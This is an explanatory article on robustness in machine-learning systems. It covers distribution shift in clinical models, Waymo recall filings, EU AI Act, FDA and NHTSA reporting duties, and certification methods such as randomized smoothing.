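# Algorithmic robustness as a safety requirement: finding and correcting failures in AI systems

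## What robustness means and how it fails

On 18 May 2026, seven driverless Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

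Robustness is the degree to which a system's performance holds up when its inputs, environment or task change. Any computer program can lack it, but the worry has grown with machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The performance of such systems can collapse after a change that looks incidental to a person. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) divides any application into a system, the task it performs and the environment in which it performs it. In a self-driving car, the driving software is the system, the passenger's destination sets the task, and roads, traffic and weather make up the environment. The car is robust if it stays safe and finds its way about equally well when the passenger picks another destination (a change of task) or when building work starts nearby (a change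 of environment). The paper notes the parallel with a definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances".

A variety is not the same as all. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, report that another ISO document has "any circumstances" at this point, which no real system could satisfy. They ask instead for two specifications, robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, make the same demand in a formula. Let T be the thing that should stay stable, usually performance, M the thing that varies, D the range over which it varies, and α the tolerance. Then T is robust to M if, for every value m in D,

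difference between T and (T when M is set to m) ≤ α.

A hospital might require, for example, that a chest X-ray model's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) drop by no more than two percentage points on any of its five scanners. Nobody could test a robustness claim that left out either the scanners or the two-point limit.

Robustness is also relative. A change can make a task harder for every system, as snow does for drivers, and Jensen and colleagues point out that even a theoretically optimal system may then do worse. A drop in performance is therefore weak evidence of poor robustness until it is compared with another system's drop under the same change. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues treat robustness as a matter of degree. Deciding whether a system counts as robust then requires choosing how large a drop to tolerate. Freiesleben and Grote expect a much tighter tolerance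 for clinical decision support than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Where failure can injure people, a system's accuracy after a change matters at least as much as the size of the drop. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, defines robustness as the difference between a system's correctness with and without a disturbance. By that measure, a model that is right 60% of the time in every hospital is more robust than one that drops from 98% to 90% in a new hospital, even though any patient would prefer the second model.

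Jensen and colleagues distinguish three ways of achieving robustness. An *invariant* system does not react to changes in its conditions. For example, a car that drives identically in all lighting and on all surfaces may keep its delivery times steady, though perhaps not its safety. A *responsive* system adjusts to present conditions but retains nothing afterward, as when a car slows down on a road covered by snow or leaves. An *adaptive* system changes itself through experience, as when a car learns how wind-driven dust affects its braking. Other things being equal, they prefer invariance because it needs no time to take effect, but they expect responsive and adaptive systems to cope with a wider range of changes. One car can combine all three.

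No system has to withstand everything. Its operational design domain is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather or patient groups, in which it is approved to operate. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, ties robustness to a similar boundary. Inside it, an application should handle disturbed inputs without error as far as possible. Inputs that it could not process sensibly or safely should be intercepted, which the catalogue treats as a separate problem. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), likewise wants a high-risk system to detect when it has left its intended domain and to be able to stop in a controlled way.

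A developer can therefore deal with a weakness by shrinking the domain. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed, and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company responded the same day by excluding more of the conditions in which its cars might encounter flooded high-speed roads. This made the cars less likely to encounter a flood but did not improve how they handle one.

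### How the data change

Machine-learning researchers describe changed conditions as distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use. When the shift develops over time in a deployed system, people often call it drift, though they also use that word for the resulting loss of performance. If x is an input, such as a patient's symptoms, and y is the outcome the model should predict, then P(x) and P(y) give the frequency of each, and P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome given the input.

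In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of each outcome for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. Something close to this happened in early 2020, when hospitals cancelled elective operations and kept their sicker patients. *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, from IHPI, a health-policy institute at the University of Michigan, reports that daily alerts from a model predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) rose by 43% while the hospitals cut their patient numbers by 35%. Alerts about sicker patients are not necessarily wrong, but staff still had to deal with them.

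*Label shift* is a change in the frequency of the outcome, P(y), while P(x|y), how each outcome appears in the inputs, stays fixed. The standard example is an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but it produces the same symptoms as before (*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, 2019). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health measures, demographic change and new clinical practice as other reasons prevalence changes. The assumption that P(x|y) stays fixed is reasonable when the outcome causes the inputs, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, so it suits medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. P(y|x) does change under label shift, since the same cough is more likely to be caused by the disease during an outbreak.

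In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes for a reason other than a change in prevalence. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that has learned to treat a doctor's order for a lactate test as a warning sign, since doctors order the test when they suspect sepsis. If the hospital then tells staff to order the test more often, the order becomes a much weaker sign of sepsis, even though patients' physiology hasn't changed.

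A single event can cause more than one of these shifts. The pandemic changed the mix of patients and also made bacterial sepsis a less likely explanation for a fever. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that a University of Michigan committee had switched off its sepsis model by April 2020 because of false alerts. Writers also do not always keep the types of shift separate. Freiesleben and Grote cite COVID variants that less often caused a dry cough or a loss of smell as an example of label shift, but by the definitions above this is concept shift, because the symptoms of the disease had changed.

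### The same test in two places

Label shift does damage that is easy to miss but can be shown with simple arithmetic. Suppose a hospital has a test that flags 90 of every 100 ill patients (90% sensitivity) and clears 95 of every 100 healthy ones (95% specificity). The hospital first uses the test on a ward where 10% of patients are ill, and then to screen a population where 1% are.

| For every 10,000 patients | 10% ill | 1% ill |
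|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 15% |
| Missed cases and false alarms together | 550 | 505 |

If p is the proportion of people who are ill, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.90p / (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p)). This is two in three on the ward and about one in seven in the screening programme. The test is the same in both settings, but in screening the healthy outnumber the ill by 99 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. If the software attached a probability of 67% to each alarm, its calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) would be good on the ward and very poor in screening.

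The last row of the table shows that total errors fell. A developer who watched only overall accuracy would record a slight improvement just when doctors had good reason to stop believing the alarms. This is why developers have to decide what should be robust before they measure anything.

In principle, we can estimate the prevalence of the disease in a new group without knowing which patients are ill. The test raises alarms for 13.5% of patients on the ward and 5.85% in screening. Anyone who knows its sensitivity and specificity can calculate the prevalence from the alarm rate, which for screening gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) develops a general method that likewise needs only a model's predictions on the new cases, even when the model is inaccurate. Both methods assume that P(x|y) has not changed.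 Screening tends to find earlier and milder disease than a hospital ward does, and if the test misses more of those cases, its sensitivity falls and the calculation gives the wrong prevalence.

### Three measures of error

Three quantities distinguish these matters. Let f be the model, with a loss of 1 when its answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let P be the original data, Q the shifted data, and U(x) the set of allowed altered versions of the input x.

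- Original error: the average loss of f(x) over cases (x, y) from P.
- Shifted error: the average loss of f(x) over cases (x, y) from Q.
- Worst-case error: the average, over cases from P, of the largest loss that any x′ in U(x) produces.

Worst-case error is used to study attacks. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), a paper in learning theory, lets the adversary pick any point in U(x), so the whole case counts as an error if even one alteration succeeds.

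A model's original, shifted and worst-case errors can be far apart. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, mentions a model that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. Suppose that half of the pictures in the original data show cows, that 98% of those have grass in them, and that 98% of the other pictures have none. A model that answers "cow" whenever it finds grass has an original error of 2%. Suppose the model is then used on a coast where half the pictures still show cows, but half of those cows stand on sand. It misses half of the cows and still errs on 2% of the pictures without cows, so the shifted error is 26%. If U(x) includes changes of background, grass can be removed from every picture of a cow and added to every other picture, so the worst-case error is 100%.

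The original error did not reveal this, because cows on sand were so rare in the original data that mistakes about them barely affected the average. The worst-case error can never be lower than the original error, as long as leaving the input unchanged counts as an allowed change. The shifted error can be lower, and in the screening example it was, slightly. Mathematicians can sometimes prove an upper limit on the worst-case error, a guarantee known as certified robustness, but only for a set U(x) that they have defined beforehand.

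Developers normally measure the original error by holding back part of their data for a test. Freiesleben and Grote say this gives a good estimate of future error, assuming that future data resemble past data. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, holds that such tests almost always overstate real-world performance. It calls for external validation, which tests the model on patients and settings that played no part in building it, and warns that success at one outside hospital does not guarantee success at another.

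The gap can be modest overall, even after most of a decade, and still be serious for the patients it affects. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* used patients from 2017–2019 to test a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. For every 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than expected from its earlier performance.

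### Accident and attack

Definitions of robustness differ on whether it includes resistance to deliberate attacks. Jensen and colleagues exclude such attacks because they more commonly come under "security" or "resilience", but much of the technical literature includes them. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, finds two main branches of research, one on adversarial perturbations (changes to an input chosen to make a model fail) and one on natural perturbations. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) sorted 274 publications and identified eight concepts of robustness, including robustness to missing data, mislabelled examples, shifts between sites, and adversarial attacks.

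In what follows, robustness covers both accidents and attacks, because the weakness lies in the model in either case. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* counts adversarial examples under robustness for this reason, since they generally express faults in the model that matter even when nobody is attacking. For example, the classifier that relies on grass can fail because a prankster edited the image or because the herd is on a beach, and both failures come from the same shortcut. There is still a case for the narrower usage. An attacker looks for a car's weak spots, so an average over likely conditions may be a fair measure of how the car handles weather but useless for measuring how it withstands attack.

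### From noticing to checking

A failure of robustness occurs when a system performs worse because conditions have changed, so not every mistake is one. The test in the table, for example, raises false alarms for 5% of healthy patients even in the data used to establish its specificity, and its users accepted that rate when they adopted it. Investigators can seldom tell from a single wrong answer whether a change in conditions caused it. They need either error rates from before and after the change, or the same case with and without it, such as one stretch of road with and without cones.

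A faulty update is a different kind of failure, in which the developer has changed the system but the world has stayed the same. Developers can usually detect it by running the previous version on the same inputs. If the old version handles them and the new one doesn't, the update caused the failure, and restoring the old version may be the quickest fix. If both versions fail in the new conditions and both succeed in the old ones, restoring the old version won't help. Waymo left the cause field blank in its filing on the construction zones, so the filing doesn't show whether an earlier update introduced the wrong priorities.

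Dealing with a failure takes four steps, and an organisation can go wrong at any of them. The first is to notice the failure by monitoring the deployed system's inputs, outputs or results. Some of these take longer to measure than others. A hospital can count alarms on the day they sound, but may wait weeks to learn which patients were ill. The second step is to diagnose the cause, which determines the correction. If prevalence has changed, developers may only need to adjust the model's probabilities, but after a concept shift the old data have become misleading and they need new cases with known outcomes.

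The correction, or corrective action, is any change made to the system or its conditions of use because of the failure, such as retraining it, setting a new alarm threshold, narrowing its domain or switching it off. A recall is a formal, regulated correction, and for software it often means an update. Finally, someone has to check that the correction works on cases that weren't used to design it, and that performance in the old conditions hasn't got worse. Waymo's record shows why this check has to be thorough. The company told NHTSA that after its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, it restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. A month later, the seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones.

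## What laws and standards require

Waymo had to file its report on the construction zones because US law gives a vehicle manufacturer five working days to tell NHTSA about a defect once the company has determined that the defect affects safety. The rule does not mention robustness because it depends on the danger to people rather than the technical cause. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, makes robustness itself a legal requirement. The Act lists desirable ethical principles for AI and makes some of them binding for high-risk systems, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices one by one and can approve changes to them in advance.

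### Which systems the AI Act covers

A system can count as high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, as it does for recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. A system can also count as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Much diagnostic software qualifies this way.

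Driverless cars are largely exempt from the EU's AI Act. EU vehicle law is listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and the article on robustness is not one of them. Lawmakers expect the vehicle rules to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course".

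Article 15, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the systems it covers to maintain "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" consistently throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Providers may, but need not, achieve this through redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. For example, a triage tool might pass patients to a nurse whenever a sensor stops working.

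Providers of systems that keep learning while in use must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops that remain. For example, suppose a sepsis model flags patients, doctors treat them early, and many never develop sepsis. If the model then learns from those records, it may start to rate the same warning signs as low risk.

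Article 15 treats attacks separately, under cybersecurity, so the Act uses "robustness" in the narrow sense that Jensen and colleagues prefer. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples, tampering with training data or pre-trained components, and attacks on confidentiality. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general cybersecurity law, can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but not its robustness requirements, so far as the product's declaration of conformity covers the cybersecurity requirements.

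### When a system fails in use

Suppose a hospital uses a triage model, and a new strain of flu makes the model miss seriously ill patients. Under the Act, the hospital is the deployer and the company that developed the model is the provider.

Under Article 26, the hospital must monitor the model according to the provider's instructions. It must also make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the model's purpose, which in effect requires it to watch for covariate shift. If it has reason to think the model may endanger people even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately.

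The hospital must also keep the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months. That may be too short for diagnosis, because a hospital that keeps only the minimum can't compare this winter's errors with last winter's, so it may not be able to tell a new failure from a seasonal one.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act also requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still complies. The data may come from deployers. Lawmakers originally told the Commission to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. To give providers more flexibility, the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

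If a provider has reason to think its system no longer conforms to the Act, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system "immediately". If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. A fall in performance triggers Article 20 only if the system drops below the appropriate level or breaks some other requirement.

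Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days at most. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Each period starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so no deadline applies to a failure that nobody notices.

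After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps investigators compare the old and new versions, which is often necessary for diagnosis. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries and deaths fall under the EU's existing device regulations, which have similar deadlines.

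The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on such details by 2 August 2025. It published a draft for consultation on 26 September, eight weeks late, according to its notice *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

### When the European duties start

Most of these duties do not yet apply. Articles 15, 20 and 26 were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, made it law a few days before the deadline. The articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed by use in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that qualify as regulated products under Annex I. The main reasons the Omnibus gives for the delay are that technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

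The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so they have formally applied since August 2026. However, it postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. A provider seemingly cannot owe duties for a high-risk system before the law classifies any system as high-risk, so these articles, too, will probably have little practical effect until December 2027.

Even then, many systems will be exempt, because the Act will apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption also covers new copies of an old model. It gives providers an incentive to leave weaknesses in old systems alone, since redesigning a system to fix one may mean having to meet every requirement for high-risk systems.

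The rules for medical software could change further. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people equally well, and it may limit Article 15 and other duties accordingly.

### The most capable general models

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities could cause harm on a large scale, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Its purpose is to find and reduce systemic risks, so the article does not require a model to withstand every attack.

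Providers must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days, though a voluntary code of practice does. Which incidents must be reported is open to argument. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

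### Medical devices in the United States

An American manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This is a problem for machine learning because retraining may be the best response to drift, and developers may need to do it often. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which specifies updates in advance.

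The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control those risks. For example, a company that makes a chest X-ray model might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner and promise to release the update only if sensitivity on a fixed set of test cases stays above 90%. The company can release an update that passes without a new application, but the plan doesn't authorize the release of one that fails.

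FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but an approved plan does, because it is part of the device's authorisation. The plan is a limited safeguard against drift, because it covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw and permits updates without requiring them.

The FDA has been slower to settle how manufacturers should detect drift. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, recommending that manufacturers consider the whole life of a device and describe how they would monitor its performance after release. In September 2025 it asked the public for comments on measuring the performance of such devices in real use, including which measures and data sources people relied on, what should trigger further action, and how organisations responded when performance declined. The request created no duties, and the questions suggest that the FDA had not yet decided how much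 drift was acceptable.

The binding rules are older and apply to all medical devices. A manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A manufacturer that corrects or removes devices to reduce a health risk must report this within ten working days of starting.

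These rules work better for sudden failures, such as a pump stopping, than for a model that gradually gets worse. If a sepsis model misses one patient, that case seldom reveals the decline, so no single case would prompt a report.

### Vehicles in the United States

Under American vehicle law, a safety defect is one that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have such a defect must report it within five working days under 49 CFR Part 573. The report describes the defect, the vehicles involved, the events that led to the decision and the planned remedy. The manufacturer must then notify owners and fix the vehicles free of charge. A company that owns its whole driverless fleet, as Waymo does, can often complete the recall with a software update.

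The five days start with the manufacturer's own decision, so a company can delay the report by deciding slowly. NHTSA can press the company to decide by investigating. The agency's defects office first screens complaints, crash reports and other information. If it sees a possible pattern, it opens a *preliminary evaluation* and usually asks the manufacturer for data. It then either closes the case or upgrades it to an *engineering analysis*, with more detailed tests and inspections. If it finds a safety defect, it can ask the company for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can hold a public meeting, make a formal decision, order a recall and defend the order in court. Manufacturers often recall vehicles voluntarily before then.

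Since 2021, a separate Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under NHTSA's June 2025 version, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital. They must report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000.

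The order helps NHTSA notice failures that a manufacturer has not yet recognised as defects, but it covers only failures that end in a crash. If a driverless car enters a closed lane and hits nothing, the order does not require a report, although the manufacturer may still have to report a defect under Part 573.

### Voluntary frameworks and standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: *govern* (assign responsibility), *map* (establish the context and the risks), *measure* and *manage*. It adopts the ISO definition of robustness. It recommends monitoring systems in use and having a way to switch off those that no longer behave as intended. By design, it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

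The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers testing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which can prove that a network has a given robustness property. European standards bodies have also considered adopting Part 2, according to *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, an entry in Genorma's catalogue of standards. Neither part sets a minimum level of robustness for products.

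Standards like these do not bind anyone until a law, regulator or contract adopts them. A 2024 FDA rule made ISO 13485, a quality management standard, part of the agency's medical device regulations from February 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, following standards is optional. When the EU officially publishes a "harmonised" standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Providers who use other methods have to show that those methods are good enough.

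Those standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, which Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists as EN 18286. DIN, the German standards body, lists a combined draft on accuracy and robustness in its project entry *AI trustworthiness framework*. It also lists a separate part on robustness, a project that began on 4 August 2026, two days after Article 15 was originally due to take effect.

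### The duties compared

| Regime | What triggers action | Who must act | How fast | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems: correction | Reason to consider that the system breaks the Act | Provider | Immediately | None |
| EU, high-risk systems: suspension | Reason to consider that correct use may present a risk | Deployer | Without undue delay | None |
| EU, high-risk systems: reporting | Serious incident | Provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure | None |
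| EU, general models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Provider | Without undue delay | None for performance; 10²⁵ operations helps decide which models are covered |
| US medical devices: reporting | Possible link to death or serious injury, or a dangerous malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | None |
| US medical devices: planned updates | A change described in the approved plan | Manufacturer | Tests must precede release | Set in each plan |
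| US vehicles: defects | Manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists | Manufacturer | 5 working days | None |
| US vehicles: crashes | Crash with automation recently in use | Manufacturer or operator | 5 days, or monthly for less serious crashes | $1,000 of damage for monthly reports |

None of these regimes sets a general minimum for robustness. The only performance figures are those that manufacturers propose for their own devices and the FDA accepts.

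### Is "appropriate" too vague to enforce?

Critics can object that a duty to be appropriately robust is barely a duty at all. Article 15 does not specify robustness of what or robustness to what, the two questions posed by Tamponi and colleagues. If the sensitivity of a triage model fell from 90% to 84%, one provider might withdraw the model while a competitor with the same results kept selling, and an authority would struggle to show that either had misread the law. Article 20 requires immediate correction, but nobody can say when that duty began unless someone has established what level is appropriate. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

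In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the Omnibus changes to the EU AI Act more cosmetic than real and argues that they only give Brussels more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, not that it is vague. But vagueness can add to the burden, because a cautious provider may treat an unclear requirement as a very strict one.

Defenders of the wording can reply that any single number would be wrong for most uses. A specificity of 95% is acceptable on a hospital ward but produces mostly false alarms in screening. A figure strict enough for screening could keep a useful test off the ward. Legislators cannot work out the right figure for every product in advance, and would struggle to keep the figures up to date.

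American vehicle law also shows that a vague standard can become workable. "Unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold, yet it has supported recalls since the 1960s. In *United States v. General Motors*, a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, including under foreseeable abuse by owners. What counts as significant depends on facts such as how often the part fails and how serious the results are.

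The precedent is only partly reassuring. Regulators and courts had years to develop the standard, and they could count broken wheels. Every car in a driverless fleet may run the same software and share a weakness that appears only under rare conditions, so the number of failures depends heavily on how often those conditions happened to arise.

The defenders are right that the statute should not contain a universal number, but a regulator could still hold each company to a figure the company commits to for its own product, as the FDA does with its change control plans. Article 13 of the AI Act goes partway by requiring the instructions to state the level of robustness at which the provider tested the system and the foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. An authority could at least check whether the system still performs as stated.

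However, a provider that chooses its own test can choose an easy one. A model may look very robust if its maker has tried it on only two similar scanners. The missing standards could help most by setting the range of changes, D in Freiesleben and Grote's formula, for each kind of product. For instance, a standard could list the scanners and patient groups on which developers must test every chest X-ray model. It could then let the tolerance, α, depend on the use.

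## Theory: what can be proved about robustness

A standard could list the changes a product must withstand and how much performance it may lose, but someone would still have to show that the product complies. Testers can try only some of those changes, whereas a proof can cover all of them if its assumptions hold. In machine learning, those assumptions are often harder to check than the proof.

### Computing the safe range

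Freiesleben and Grote's formula starts from a chosen range of changes, D. When software is simple enough to model completely, engineers can compute the range instead. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) defines a system's robustness as the largest set of deviations in its environment under which a safety property still holds.

One example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. In the normal environment, E, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. The safety property is that a component called the flattener is in place whenever the machine fires X-rays. The model represents the nurse and the machine each as a finite list of states, with the actions that lead from one state to another. A deviation,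 d, is a set of extra transitions added to E, such as pressing the up arrow after choosing a beam. The machine is robust to d if it never violates the safety property in the enlarged environment. There can be several largest sets of extra transitions to which the machine is robust, because two deviations may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. The collection of these sets is the system's *safety envelope*.

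Ordinary verification shows only that the Therac-25 is safe when the nurse follows the normal procedure. The envelope shows that it also stays safe when the nurse repeatedly presses enter or the up arrow after choosing a beam. However, it tolerates less than a sister machine, the Therac-20. Comparing the two envelopes exposed the critical software bug, and correcting it in the model made the machines equally robust. A safety manager could also use envelopes to choose between two designs that both pass verification, or to check that a system's operational design domain lies inside the safe range.

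Checking every possible deviation is impractical. An environment with only five states and four actions has 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 possible transitions, which can form about 10³⁰ different sets. Meira-Góes and colleagues found a faster method, but engineers still have to write down every relevant state of the environment, which they can do for a keyboard but not for a city street.

If the environment is partly random, engineers can measure how far a disturbance pushes a system from its intended behaviour. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023), in *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, call a drone's software *adaptable* if the drone returns to its course within a set time after a gust of wind, and *reliable* if the gust hardly moves it. Their algorithm estimates both properties from simulated runs, so its accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated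 wind is.

### A guarantee around each input

Nobody can write down a safety property such as "the model recognises cows" in terms of pixels. Researchers can, however, prove that a classifier's answer stays the same when the pixels change slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do this without analysing the inside of the network, which at the time was feasible only for fairly small ones. Their procedure works with any classifier f:

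1. Make many copies of the input x, and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run f on all the copies.
3. Return the most common answer, or abstain if no answer is clearly ahead.

The whole procedure amounts to a new, "smoothed" classifier, g. Let p₁ be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every alteration of x smaller than

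R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of an alteration is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an alteration of this size could change 1,000 values by about 9 levels each on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

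The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with the two probabilities. Changing x by a distance r shifts all its noisy copies by r. The probability of the original answer falls most if all of f's wrong answers lie on the far side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. With two classes, it then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ). In the example, a change of length 1 reduces it from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority, and a change of length 1.16 reduces it to 50%. A real network may keep its answer under larger changes, but nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

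The theorem assumes nothing about f, but developers have to estimate p₁ by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Predicting from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds but gives no certified radius. Certification is therefore too slow for a car to use while driving, and is better suited to evaluating a model before release.

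The radius guarantees that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. After a concept shift, a correct answer may become wrong while its certificate stays valid. Alterations that people barely notice can also be far outside the radius. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so brightening each by 1% of the full range makes an alteration of length 3.9, more than three times the certified 1.16. The model may well handle that, but there is no guarantee. Fog or a new scanner changes an image much more. An attacker who can't change the answer may also still be able to make g abstain often, which matters if abstaining stops a car or sends every patient to an overworked nurse.

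This kind of certificate is therefore useful against someone who can make small changes to a digital image, but it gives almost no evidence about how the system will handle changes in weather.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adding noise makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that more noise allowed larger certified radii but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of photographs that the model classified correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

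| Noise, σ | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Networks trained on adversarial examples also tend to lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss can be unavoidable, and prove it for an artificial two-class task.

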